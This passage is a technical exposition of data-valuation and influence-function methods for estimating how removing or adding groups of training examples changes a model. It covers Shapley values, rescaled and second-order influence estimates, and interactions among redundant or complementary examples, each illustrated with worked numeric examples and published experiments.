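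The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a way of dividing credit. Let v(T) be the performance of a model trained on a subset T of the data. The marginal contribution of example i to T is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), so a positive contribution means that adding the example helps. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) gives the Shapley value of i as

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

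where the sum runs over all subsets T that do not contain i, and |T| is the number of examples in T. The weights give every subset size the same total importance, from the empty set to all the other n − 1 examples. The Banzhaf value, as *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) explains, is a plain average over all the subsets. The leave-one-out effect uses only one of them, the set of all the other examples.

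Averaging over subsets gives credit to examples that have substitutes. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small artificial data set of several clusters and one isolated point. Removing any single point from a cluster doesn't move the classifier's boundary, so only the isolated point has a nonzero leave-one-out value. The clustered points have nonzero Shapley values, which are smaller in larger clusters. When data complement each other, leave-one-out values are larger than Shapley values, as *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) observes. If a model needs both of two data sets, removing either one destroys all of the model's value, but the Shapley value gives each data set half of the credit.

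A group can also have a Shapley value. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) divides the training data into N groups and averages each group's contribution over all subsets of the other groups. For ten groups, the exact calculation requires results for 1,024 combinations of groups, most of which differ greatly from the actual model's training data. Calculating the ten leave-k-out effects requires only the full model and ten retrained ones.

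The example of the thousand copies of a rule shows why Shapley values cannot replace removal effects. Shapley values always add up to the difference in performance between training on everything and training on nothing. With θ as the measure of performance, that difference is 0.990, so each of the identical copies has a value of 0.00099. This is about a hundred times the effect of removing a single copy from the full data, because a Shapley value averages over training sets of different sizes, including small ones in which one more copy changes θ a lot. The values of 500 copies add up to 0.495, but removing 500 copies lowers θ by only 0.0097.

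## How well the estimate predicts group removal in simple models

When the model is a mean, group influence underestimates the effect of removing a group by a factor that is easy to calculate in advance. A classifier fitted to real data has no such formula, and the only sure way to find the error is to retrain the model without the group. Koh and colleagues did this thousands of times with logistic regression and softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. With the penalty they used, both models have a single best fit, so any error in the predicted effect comes from the estimate rather than from randomness in training.

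### Retraining without 1,700 groups

The experiments covered five data sets, which differ widely in the number of features per example:

| Data set | What the model predicts | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | whether a patient will return to hospital | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | whether an email is spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | whether a photograph shows a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
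| MNIST | which digit someone wrote | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

Koh and colleagues tried to make the estimate as inaccurate as possible, so they looked for groups whose removal would change the model a lot. They chose 100 group sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and built five groups of each size: one of examples with similar values of one feature, one from a cluster of similar examples, one from a cluster of examples with similar gradients, one drawn at random from a single class, and one drawn at random from the whole data set.

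That gave 500 groups per data set. Koh and colleagues used influence scores to form another 1,200. For each of six test cases, three chosen at random and three with the highest loss, they drew 100 groups from the training examples with the most positive scores and 100 from those with the most negative. A large group has to include examples with less extreme scores, so its average influence tends to be weaker. To separate the effect of group size from that of average influence, they drew some of the small groups from a wider pool, which made their average influence weaker too. MNIST had slightly fewer than 1,700 groups because no single digit makes up a quarter of the data.

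For each group they predicted the change in three targets: the model's raw output for a test case, the loss on that test case, and the self-loss, which is the loss on the removed examples. They left out the raw output for MNIST because it has no clear meaning with ten classes. Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every combination of data set and target they tested. This measure is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

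Part of this agreement is easy to achieve because the largest groups are a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. This is especially true of the self-loss, which is summed over the group's members. A correlation across all sizes therefore doesn't measure how well the estimate ranks groups of equal size.

The predicted effects usually had the right sign but were too small, and their magnitudes were often far off. The exception was the loss on a test case when removing the group lowered it. This loss follows an upward-bending curve as the parameters move, and a straight line touching that curve runs below it, so the straight-line prediction tends to understate rises in the loss and can overstate falls.

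This last error comes from the target function, not from the predicted parameters, so a simple remedy is to estimate the new parameters with the influence function and then compute the test loss at those parameters. Koh and colleagues found that this improves estimates of the change in test loss but does little for estimates of the change in self-loss. Heo and colleagues instead add a correction for each pair of examples in the group.

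### When a ranking is enough

A correct ranking is enough if someone will check the top of the list. A team that can retrain its model ten times can use the scores to choose ten data sources to leave out, one at a time, and then measure the actual effects. A ranking can also be enough for comparing sources, as when Koh and colleagues compared crowdworkers, and automatic labelling rules, by the influence of the data each produced.

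The size of the predicted effect matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a hospital will delete a clinic's records only if this raises the model's error rate by less than one percentage point. If the predicted rise is 0.6 points, the hospital would delete the records, but the actual rise might be 1.2. Cross-validation has a similar problem. It relies on the average self-loss over many groups, so an estimate that is always too low makes the model look better on new data than it is. Koh and colleagues' analysis explains a downward bias of this kind that earlier researchers had noticed.

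The size of the error also matters for machine unlearning. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, the main methods with provable guarantees estimate the model that training without the deleted data would have produced, and add random noise to hide the remaining error. A larger possible error requires more noise, which makes the resulting model worse.

Koh and colleagues suggest that group influence could serve as an approximate lower bound on the actual effect. A large estimate would then be evidence that a group matters, since the actual effect would probably be even larger, but a small estimate would not show that a group is harmless.

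Rank correlation does not measure errors of magnitude, which is a reason to report a second measure. Choi and colleagues also use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average effect. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of 100 numbers, the predicted effect of removing 50 of them is always half the actual effect, so over random groups of 50 the rank correlation is 1 but R² is 0.75. For groups of 90, the prediction is a tenth of the actual effect, and R² falls to 0.19 while the rank correlation is still 1.

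### Two sources of error

Koh and colleagues used the Newton step estimate, which predicts a parameter shift of (H − H_S)⁻¹ Σ gⱼ, to split the error of group influence:

actual effect − group influence = (actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − group influence)

When the loss is not quadratic, the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples changes as the parameters move, so the Newton estimate differs from the actual effect. Koh and colleagues prove a bound on this difference that is inversely proportional to the cube of σ + λ, where σ is the lowest curvature of the training loss without its penalty and λ is the curvature that the penalty adds.

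Group influence differs from the Newton estimate because it ignores the curvature that is lost when the group is removed. If f is curved, that adds to the difference. When Koh and colleagues compared the Newton estimate with retraining, it was very accurate on most of the data sets, though less so on Diabetes. They left out MNIST because the calculation took too much computation. Most of the error in group influence therefore came from using the wrong curvature, which is known before any retraining.

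As with the mean, this usually makes the estimate too small. If the group supplies a fraction s of the curvature in some direction, the Newton estimate moves the parameters 1/(1 − s) times as far in that direction as group influence does.

For the self-loss, one can almost prove that group influence underestimates the actual effect. Let r be the highest curvature of the training loss divided by λ. Apart from terms that shrink as 1/λ³, the Newton estimate is between 1 and 1 + 3r/2 + r²/2 times the group influence. The upper limit is very loose when the penalty is weak. With r = 100, it is 5,151 times the group influence, whereas the effects in the experiments lay close to a single curve. The theory therefore explains why the estimate is too low, but not why it ranked the groups so well.

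Koh and colleagues prove a similar result for the raw output on a test case, but only for groups of copies of one example. For such a group, the Newton estimate is at most 1 + r times the group influence. It equals this limit for the thousand copies of a rule, where r is 100.

### How the sign can be wrong

If the members of a group differ, no such limit holds for a test case, and the prediction can have the wrong sign. When the group supplies most of the curvature in one direction and little in another, group influence gets both the direction and the length of the parameter shift wrong.

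A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose θ_A is the mean of ten numbers from hospital A, θ_B is the mean of ten numbers from hospital B, and the target is the difference f = θ_A − θ_B. We remove a group of eight numbers from A, which average 1 above A's mean, and two from B, which average 5 above B's mean.

| Quantity | Predicted change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| θ_A | −0.8 | −4.0 |
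| θ_B | −1.0 | −1.25 |
| f = θ_A − θ_B | +0.2 | −2.75 |

The group supplies 80% of the curvature for θ_A and 20% for θ_B, so the exact change is 5 times the predicted change for θ_A and 1.25 times for θ_B. Both parameters move in the predicted direction, but the difference between them moves opposite to its predicted direction.

Koh and colleagues built a larger example from 120 artificial points in 60 dimensions, split evenly between two classes, and used a very weak penalty. From all pairs of points, they kept the 120 for which group influence and the Newton estimate shifted the parameters in the most different directions. They then solved for a test input that made the two estimates as unrelated as possible across these pairs. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs.

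Here they compared group influence with the Newton estimate rather than with retrained models, and they chose the pairs and the test input to produce the failure. The example therefore shows that such failures are possible, but it isn't evidence that they are common. Still, each group held only two of the 120 points, so group influence can have the wrong sign even when a small fraction of the data is removed, if there are few examples per parameter.

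In another artificial example, each group contained only copies of a single point, so the estimate always had the right sign, but it still ranked the groups incorrectly. Koh and colleagues placed repeated points on two perpendicular axes and adjusted their distances from the origin so that the factor between the two estimates grew quickly along one axis and slowly along the other. As a result, a group with a low estimated influence could have a larger effect than a group with a high one.

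### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* describes a cheaper alternative to the Newton estimate, which applies the Newton step to each example separately and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this amounts to multiplying the influence of example i by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the example's list of features and ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability of one of the two classes. The example's leverage, hᵢ, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the curvature that the example supplies in its own direction. It plays the same role as vᵢ in Cook's formula for linear regression. For the mean of n numbers, every hᵢ is 1/n. The corrected scores are still additive.

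Leverage depends on the number of parameters, p, and on the penalty. Without a penalty, the leverages of all n examples add up to p, so their average is p/n. With 100 examples per parameter, the average is 0.01 and rescaling barely changes the scores. With two examples per parameter, the average is 0.5 and rescaling doubles a typical score. A penalty lowers the leverages because it adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

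Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found the same factor for the removal of single examples in *Newfluence*. They proved that, for a class of penalized models with random features, the ordinary influence score is about 1 − hᵢ times the true effect when p is comparable to n. Because the factor varies between examples, the score can rank a highly influential example too low.

They also simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples. With a weak penalty, the average leverage was about 0.69, so a typical influence score was less than a third of the true effect. Influence functions still put about 94% of pairs of training examples in the right order, and the corrected estimate did so for almost all pairs. With a penalty a thousand times stronger, the average leverage fell to about 0.05, and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

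*Rescaled Influence Functions* tests the correction on groups. Its main comparison used five classification tasks: dogs versus fish, cats versus dogs, trucks versus cars, spam detection, and natural versus artificial sounds. The image and sound features came from pretrained neural networks, and only a logistic regression on top of them was fitted to the task. Some groups were random, some consisted of a random example and its nearest neighbours, and some came from the examples with the most extreme influence scores. The groups ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the training data, with 40 sizes for each selection method.

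In nearly every case, the rescaled predictions were close to both the Newton estimate and the effect of retraining, while ordinary group influence was too small. The rescaled predictions were less accurate on the sounds, where there were only 1,600 training examples for 512 features. Two further experiments varied the size of the training set and the strength of the penalty. On film reviews, group influence was accurate when examples far outnumbered features and got worse as the training set shrank. On the dogs and fish, which have more features than training examples, group influence was accurate only under a strong penalty. Rescaling worked well over a much wider range of training set sizes and penalties.

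A test with corrupted data showed the same difference for single examples. The experimenters gave a test image of a car or a truck the wrong label, added it to the training set, and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. Influence functions tended to understate the change, and the rescaled scores came much closer. A search for corrupted data that relies on influence functions may therefore miss the examples that do the most damage.

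The factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) also helps explain the high rank correlations that had puzzled Koh and colleagues. If all examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every group's score by nearly the same number and leaves the order unchanged, though the order can change when leverages differ. On the photographs of cats and dogs, groups chosen in different ways had different ratios of predicted to actual effect. Ordinary group influence ranked these groups incorrectly, but the rescaled scores remained accurate.

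### How the error grows

Rubinstein and Hopkins, who also devised the rescaled estimate, worked out how the errors depend on the group size k, the number of examples n and the number of parameters p. They studied logistic regression on random features from a normal distribution, with k and p much smaller than √n. The table gives rates of growth for the error in the parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

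| Error | Random group | Worst group of size k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton estimate compared with retraining | kp/n² | (kp + k²)/n² |
| Group influence compared with the Newton estimate | (k + p)√(kp)/n² | (k² + p√(kp))/n² |

Removing a random group typically shifts the parameters by about √(kp)/n. As a fraction of this shift, the error of group influence grows as (k + p)/n, and the error of the Newton estimate grows as √(kp)/n. Group influence is therefore accurate only when k/n, the fraction of the data removed, and p/n, the number of parameters per example, are both small. The Newton estimate has the greatest advantage when k and p are very different, because √(kp) is then much smaller than k + p. For the worst possible group, the Newton estimate has a clear advantage only when p is much larger than k.

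The two terms in (k + p)/n can be corrected separately. The p/n term is the average leverage, which the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) corrects for. The k/n term is the share of the curvature lost when a random group is removed, and multiplying by n/(n − k) corrects for that. Rubinstein and Hopkins call the estimate with both factors a doubly rescaled influence function, and prove that for random groups it matches the Newton estimate to within kp/n², the same rate as the Newton estimate's own error. For the worst groups, the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) alone keeps the difference within the rate of that error.

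In the example of 100 numbers, the exact shift for the group of 25 is −1.333. Group influence predicts −1.0, the rescaled estimate −1.01, and the doubly rescaled estimate −1.347. The factor n/(n − k) is the same for all groups of one size, so it improves the predicted magnitudes without changing how groups of the same size rank.

Earlier proofs gave bounds too loose to explain why the Newton estimate does better. They assumed that the curvature stays above a fixed minimum at all parameter values, but the loss in logistic regression flattens as the model becomes more confident. Only the penalty guarantees a minimum, and its strength λ is usually small, so bounds that grow as 1/λ³ become very large. Rubinstein and Hopkins need a minimum only near the Newton estimate.

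Rubinstein and Hopkins's rates do not cover most of Koh and colleagues' experiments. For MNIST, √n is about 235, and the largest groups had 13,750 members. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups hold until k and p reach a fixed fraction of n. Their simulation, with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, is outside the range of the proof. In that simulation, the Newton and doubly rescaled estimates were far more accurate than the other two, especially for large groups. The same was true on film reviews. Both experiments removed only random groups.

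### Fifty copies of one example

Normally distributed features never produce two identical examples, but real data often contain copies. Suppose that 50 copies of one example are among 10,000 training examples in a logistic regression, and that each copy has a leverage of h = 0.01. Koh and colleagues' result for copies gives the Newton estimate for removing k of them as the plain sum of their influences divided by 1 − kh. For all 50 copies this is

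1/(1 − 50 × 0.01) = 2

times the plain sum. The rescaled estimate is only 1/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01 times the plain sum, however many copies are in the group:

| Copies removed, each with leverage 0.01 | Rescaled estimate ÷ plain sum | Newton estimate ÷ plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 1.01 | 10.00 |

Each rescaled score accounts for the loss of one copy's curvature while the other 49 copies stay. One copy supplies 1% of the curvature in its direction, but the 50 together supply half. Double rescaling hardly helps because the group is only 0.5% of the data, so the factor n/(n − k) raises the ratio only from 1.01 to about 1.015. Double rescaling worked for the mean because all 100 numbers share one direction, so a quarter of the data supplies exactly a quarter of the curvature.

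The theorem behind the rescaled estimate narrowly excludes this case because it assumes that examples barely interact. For logistic regression, the interaction between two examples is the leverage formula with one example on each side of H⁻¹, so the interaction between two copies equals the leverage of each. If δ is the largest interaction and h the largest leverage in the data, the theorem covers groups of up to (1 − h)/(2δ) examples. When both are 0.01, the limit is 49.5, so the theorem does not cover 50 copies.

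The guarantee wouldn't be much use for 49 copies either. The rescaled and Newton estimates differ by 0.95 times the plain sum, and the theorem's bound on that difference is about 1.6 times the plain sum. The rescaled estimate can therefore be inaccurate even when the theorem's conditions are met.

Rescaling may have done so well on groups of nearest neighbours because those neighbours were similar but not copies of one another. Examples that agree on one feature can differ on hundreds or thousands of others. Even examples that are close overall may interact little, since H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which many examples supply curvature and more to directions that set an example apart. For random features, a typical interaction is about 1/√p times a typical leverage, or less than a twentieth when p is 500.

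High leverage also limits how much an example can interact with others. Together, k copies of an example can supply at most all the curvature in their direction, so each has a leverage of at most 1/k. More generally, if an example has leverage h, the squares of its interactions with all the others add up to at most h(1 − h), which is 0.09 when h is 0.9. The correction for single examples therefore matters most where copies are rare. Good results on data with thousands of features and few examples do not carry over to large data sets full of repeats, where every leverage is small but a group can still supply most of the curvature in some direction.

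For such groups, Choi and colleagues offer a compromise between the rescaled and Newton estimates. In its simplest form, their method keeps the direction of the shift that group influence predicts and uses the curvature of the removed group to choose a better length. For the 50 copies, this multiplies the prediction by exactly 2. A single multiplier can't correct the sign in the two-hospital example, because it multiplies the changes in θ_A and θ_B by the same number. If the group is split by hospital and each part has its own multiplier, the multipliers are 5 and 1.25, and the predicted changes are exact.

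## Groups whose members overlap, complement or cancel one another

Correcting each example's score separately still misses the interaction, which is the part of a group's effect that the sum of its members' separate effects leaves out. For 25 of the 100 numbers in the earlier example, the exact effects of removing each number on its own add up to −1.01, but removing all 25 shifts the mean by −1.333. The interaction is the difference, −0.323. Because of interaction, an example that has no effect alone can matter in a group. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, removing the 4 leaves the mean at 4 and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2.

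### Redundant, complementary and opposed examples

Two training documents that are relevant to the same question are redundant if either is enough to teach the model the answer, and complementary if the model needs both. They are opposed if one lowers the model's loss on the question and the other raises it by the same amount.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) write such cases as formulas in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. The variable z_A is 1 if document A is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and z_B is defined the same way for document B. The model succeeds when z_A + z_B − z_A z_B = 1 if the documents are redundant, and when z_A z_B = 1 if they are complementary. The product z_A z_B represents the interaction, which no pair of fixed scores for A and B can reproduce.

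The effects below assume a loss of 0 when the model succeeds and 1 when it fails. "Adding" means adding to a training set that contains neither document.

| Documents | Removing both: sum of separate effects | Removing both: true effect | Adding both: sum of separate effects | Adding both: true effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Complementary | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
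| Opposed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For redundant documents, the sum understates the effect of removal and overstates the effect of addition. The interaction is the same number in both directions, because both calculations reduce to

f(neither) + f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only)

But removing useful data raises the loss, and adding it lowers the loss. An interaction of +1 therefore makes the rise larger and the fall smaller. For complementary documents, the errors are reversed.

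In linear regression, the exact effect of removing two examples has a closed form, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use to explain when effects add up. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be the exact effects of removing examples i and j separately, on a target that is linear in the parameters. Let hᵢ and hⱼ be their leverages, and let hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ be their cross-leverage, which measures how far their inputs point the same way. The effect of removing both is

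[(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(aᵢ + aⱼ) + hᵢⱼcᵢⱼ] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²]

The quantity cᵢⱼ combines the input of each example with the other's prediction error. If the cross-leverage hᵢⱼ is zero, the formula reduces to aᵢ + aⱼ and the examples do not interact. Otherwise hᵢⱼ² shrinks the denominator, which enlarges the joint effect. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and it is strongest for copies of an example with high leverage.

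The term hᵢⱼcᵢⱼ can work in the opposite direction. For example, the best straight line through five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with heights −1, −2, 1, 8 and −6 is flat, at height 0. Removing the leftmost point raises the line's height at x = 0 to 0.5, and removing the rightmost raises it to 3. Removing both raises it to only 2.33, less than removing the rightmost alone. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation, although removing either point alone raises the line there. It differs from the case of two opposed documents, whose separate effects already have opposite signs.

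### Expanding the change in the parameters

Group influence uses only the parameters' starting velocity. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, also include their acceleration. The equation for the velocity was

[H(t) − t H_S(t)] θ′(t) = Σ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ(t))

Differentiating it again, setting t = 0 and dropping the term with third derivatives of the loss gives

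θ″(0) = 2H⁻¹H_S θ′(0)

Parameters that keep this acceleration until t = 1 move by θ′(0) + ½θ″(0), or

(I + H⁻¹H_S) H⁻¹ Σ gⱼ

where I is the identity matrix. H_S and Σ gⱼ are both sums over the group, so their product contains a term for every pair of members, in which the curvature of one acts on the gradient of the other. These are the terms that a plain sum of scores lacks.

In a direction where the group supplies a share s of the curvature, the estimate multiplies the plain prediction by 1 + s. For a quadratic loss, the exact factor is 1/(1 − s), which equals 1 + s + s² + s³ and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, each further order of approximation adds the next term of this series. Using only the first term underestimates the effect by a fraction s, and using the first two underestimates it by s². The correction therefore removes a smaller fraction of the error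 as s grows. When s is 0.1, the error falls from 10% to 1%, but when s is 0.9, it falls only from 90% to 81%.

Basu and colleagues use a slightly different path. As the group loses weight, they give the remaining examples more, so that the weights always have the same total. Their theorem describes added weight. In the removal direction, with q = k/n for the fraction removed, it gives a parameter change of

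[(1 − 2q) I + H⁻¹H_S] H⁻¹ Σ gⱼ / (1 − q)²

Three examples from earlier sections show how this works:

| Example | Group influence | Second-order estimate | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 100 numbers, 25 removed | −1.0 | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| Difference between two hospitals, 10 of 20 numbers removed | +0.2 | −1.76 | −2.75 |
| 50 copies among 10,000 examples, as a multiple of the plain sum | 1 | 1.5 | 2 (Newton step) |

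The estimate is exact for the mean because the group's share of the curvature equals its share of the data, and the reweighting fully accounts for that share. It also corrects the sign for the two hospitals. The reweighting can make the estimate worse when the two shares differ a lot. If a group holds 60% of the data but only 10% of the curvature in some direction, the formula multiplies the predicted shift in that direction by −0.625, while the correct factor for a quadratic loss is 1.11.

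Basu and colleagues compared the first-order and second-order estimates with retraining, mainly for one misclassified test case per data set. They used logistic regression on 10,000 artificial points and on handwritten digits, and removed groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data. For small random groups, the second-order estimate was barely better than the first-order one. When they removed more than 36% of the digits, the second-order estimate almost always raised the correlation with the true effects by more than 40%. For groups drawn from a single digit class, the gain was at least 15% even when the groups were small. They measured linear correlation, which doesn't change if every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number. The factor 1/(1 − q)² is the same for all groups of one size, so the gain among such groups must come from the terms for pairs.

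On the digits, the second-order estimate took an average of 28 seconds per group, compared with 17 for the plain one. On a network with two hidden layers, both estimates understated the effects of removal, and their correlation with the effects measured by retraining was not statistically significant.

### Expanding the target function

Heo and colleagues leave the predicted change in the parameters alone and correct the other linear approximation, which treats f as a straight line. Let dⱼ = H⁻¹gⱼ be the predicted parameter shift from removing example j, let d_S be the sum of these shifts over the group, and let H_f be the Hessian of f at the trained parameters. Their estimate of the removal effect is

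∇fᵀd_S + ½ d_Sᵀ H_f d_S

The first term is ordinary group influence. Multiplying out the second gives a contribution for each member and each pair:

½ Σ κ(j, j) + Σ κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = dᵢᵀ H_f dⱼ

and the second sum runs over pairs of different members. (Heo and colleagues average the training loss, so their κ is n² times this one.) Only the terms for pairs describe interaction. The terms κ(j, j) would be there even if each example were removed alone.

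If f is a loss that curves upward, κ is positive for two examples that shift the parameters in similar directions and negative for two that shift them in opposite directions. The estimate for adding a group instead of removing it is −∇fᵀd_S + ½ d_Sᵀ H_f d_S. Only the linear term changes sign, as with the redundant documents. The correction therefore raises the predicted harm of removing similar, useful examples and lowers the predicted benefit of adding them.

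In the earlier case of 25 numbers removed from 100, when f is the loss on a test number equal to the old mean, group influence predicts no change, but the loss rises by 0.889. The interaction-aware estimate is ½ × (−1.0)² = 0.5, which is closer but still too low because it uses the predicted shift of −1.0 instead of the true −1.333. If f is linear in the parameters, H_f is zero and so is the correction. The method would therefore not improve the prediction for the thousand copies of a rule, where f was θ and the prediction missed 99% of the effect.

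For logistic regression, κ takes a simple form. Let σ be the model's predicted probability that an example belongs to class 1, and let y be its label, 0 or 1. The gradient of the example's loss is (σ − y)x, so

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) · x_aᵀ M x_b, with M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹

The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are in their effect on f. The factor σ − y is negative for an example of class 1 and positive for one of class 0. If two similar inputs both have σ = 0.7, the product of their σ − y factors is 0.09 when both labels are 1, and −0.21 when the labels differ. Similar examples are therefore redundant if they share a label, since both push the boundary between the classes the same way, and complementary if they don't, since they hold the boundary in place from both sides. Heo and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, where similarity depends on how the model's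 output for each example changes with the parameters.

### Six tests against retraining

To test the estimate, Heo and colleagues chose groups whose members were likely to interact. Each group held one random training example and the 399 others whose model outputs were most similar to its own (99 others for the concrete-strength data set, which was the smallest). They retrained the model without each of 50 groups in turn and measured the change in average test loss. They ran six tests. Two used handwritten digits, one with logistic regression and one with a small network. Three used small networks on pictures of clothing, concrete strength and medical measurements from Parkinson's patients, and the last used ResNet-9, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10.

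The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six tests. Its correlation was up to 0.67 higher than that of group influence, which was near zero in the hardest test. Using average test loss as the target probably helped. A trained model is already close to the lowest average loss on data like its training set, so the gradient of the average test loss is small and the curvature matters more. The gradient of the loss on a single test case is usually larger, so the gain there may be smaller.

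In theory, a complete second-order expansion needs two corrections, one for the parameters and one for the target. In these tests, adding Basu and colleagues' term to the interaction-aware estimate either made almost no difference or made the ranking much worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the parameters of neural networks, which need not change smoothly as examples lose weight, whereas a held-out loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

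### Choosing training data for a language model

Because the correction lowers the value of repeats, it can also guide the choice of new training data. Heo and colleagues add one example at a time, each time choosing the candidate i with the lowest

−∇fᵀdᵢ + d_Sᵀ H_f dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀ H_f dᵢ

where S now holds the examples already chosen. The middle term penalizes a candidate that resembles them. When the task was to choose 500 or more images from a pool of 5,000, ranking by individual influence selected mostly a few classes and trained a worse classifier than random choice did. With the penalty, the selection was as varied as a random one and led to a lower test loss.

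They then selected 13,534 instruction examples, 5% of a pool of about 270,000, to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They made a separate selection for each of seven tasks. The table gives three of the scores and the average of all seven:

| Selection method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) | SQuAD (reading) | Seven-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
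| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| Text similarity (NV-Embed) | 57.97 | 8.43 | 76.52 | 61.82 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.69 | 30.94 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

The interaction-aware method beat random choice on all seven tasks and came first on five. Half of its lead over additive influence comes from GSM8K alone. Computing the penalty took only about 50 seconds per task, after 31 GPU-hours of work that both influence methods need.

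This is weaker evidence about the estimate than the six retraining tests. The formula predicts the effect of adding a group to the data of an existing model, but the final models started again from the original Llama and trained only on the selected examples. The test shows that discouraging repeats makes a better training set, but a method could discourage repeats without estimating any effect accurately. The step-by-step search is also not guaranteed to find the best set, and errors in the approximate Hessian carry over to the scores.

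### When pairs are not enough

Both second-order methods estimate a group's effect from its members' individual effects and the interactions between pairs. Suppose any one of three documents is enough to teach a model an answer. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every individual effect and pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three raises the loss, and pairwise interactions measured at the full training set don't capture that increase.

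Heidari and colleagues avoid this by learning interactions from retrained models instead of deriving them from gradients. They divide the training data into d groups, train models on random combinations of the groups, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome for any other combination. Listing every possible interaction would take 2ᵈ numbers, so they use a sum of a few products, each with one simple factor per group. The loss for m interchangeable documents is a single product of this kind, (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z_m), so the formula can represent an interaction among many groups with few parameters.

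One test used 24 groups of data that taught a small network to chain arithmetic steps. Some groups were redundant because they taught the same step, and others were complementary because they taught different steps. A version of the method trained on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million combinations had 89% less squared error on new combinations than a formula with one fixed score per group. The gain was smaller for fine-tuning a model on facts, a task closer to ordinary use. R² rose from 0.579 with fixed scores to 0.668 with the method, so fixed scores already accounted for most of what the method could predict.

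The reference standard here is retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Hundreds of training runs are practical for small models and two dozen groups, but retraining is not practical for a large language model or for millions of separate examples.

### What a total of zero can hide

When members of a group have opposing effects, the sum of those effects can be correct but uninformative. Three groups with a predicted effect of zero show the possibilities. The first two come from the 100 numbers, where f is their mean. The third comes from the two hospitals with ten numbers each, where f is the difference between the hospitals' means.

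| Group removed | Predicted effect of each half | Predicted total | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 numbers equal to the mean | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 numbers 5 above the mean, 10 numbers 5 below | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 numbers from A averaging 1 above its mean, 2 from B averaging 4 above | −0.8 and +0.8 | 0 | −3.0 |

The estimated total is correct for the first two groups. In the hospital group, the estimated effects of the two parts cancel, but their true effects are −4.0 and +1.0. A team that saw only the total would treat all three groups alike.

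Balance also depends on the target. If f is the loss on a test number equal to the original mean, removing only the high numbers or only the low ones raises the loss from zero to 0.154, but removing both leaves it at zero, so the two halves are complementary for this target.

Choi and colleagues use geometry to show the differences between members that a group's total influence hides. For each member of a group of k examples, they place a point in parameter space at k times that member's predicted shift from the trained model. This is where the model would be if every member had the same predicted shift. For the ten high and ten low numbers, ten points lie at −1 and ten at +1, measured from the trained mean. The average of the points is exactly the group-influence estimate, which here is 0.

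They also prove that the parameters predicted by group influence minimize a simplified objective, which up to a constant is the average Bregman divergence to the points in the cloud. A Bregman divergence is a measure of difference that can be built from any convex function. Here the function is quadratic, so the divergence is half the squared distance, with more weight on directions of high curvature. The predicted parameters are therefore the centre of the cloud. The average divergence from the centre, called Bregman information, measures the spread of the points, which group influence does not capture. For a particular target, the spread is half the variance of the members' influence scores, apart from a scale factor.

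Choi and colleagues looked beyond the cloud's centre by splitting the cloud into clusters of nearby points, whose contributions always add up to the original estimate. They removed random groups of 6,000 images from a digit classifier's training set and divided each group into two clusters. In the group they show, the clusters contained 5,997 images and 3 images, and they had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across 100 such groups, the two clusters' patterns of effects were mostly unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03. Leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² of group influence from 0.978 to 0.630.

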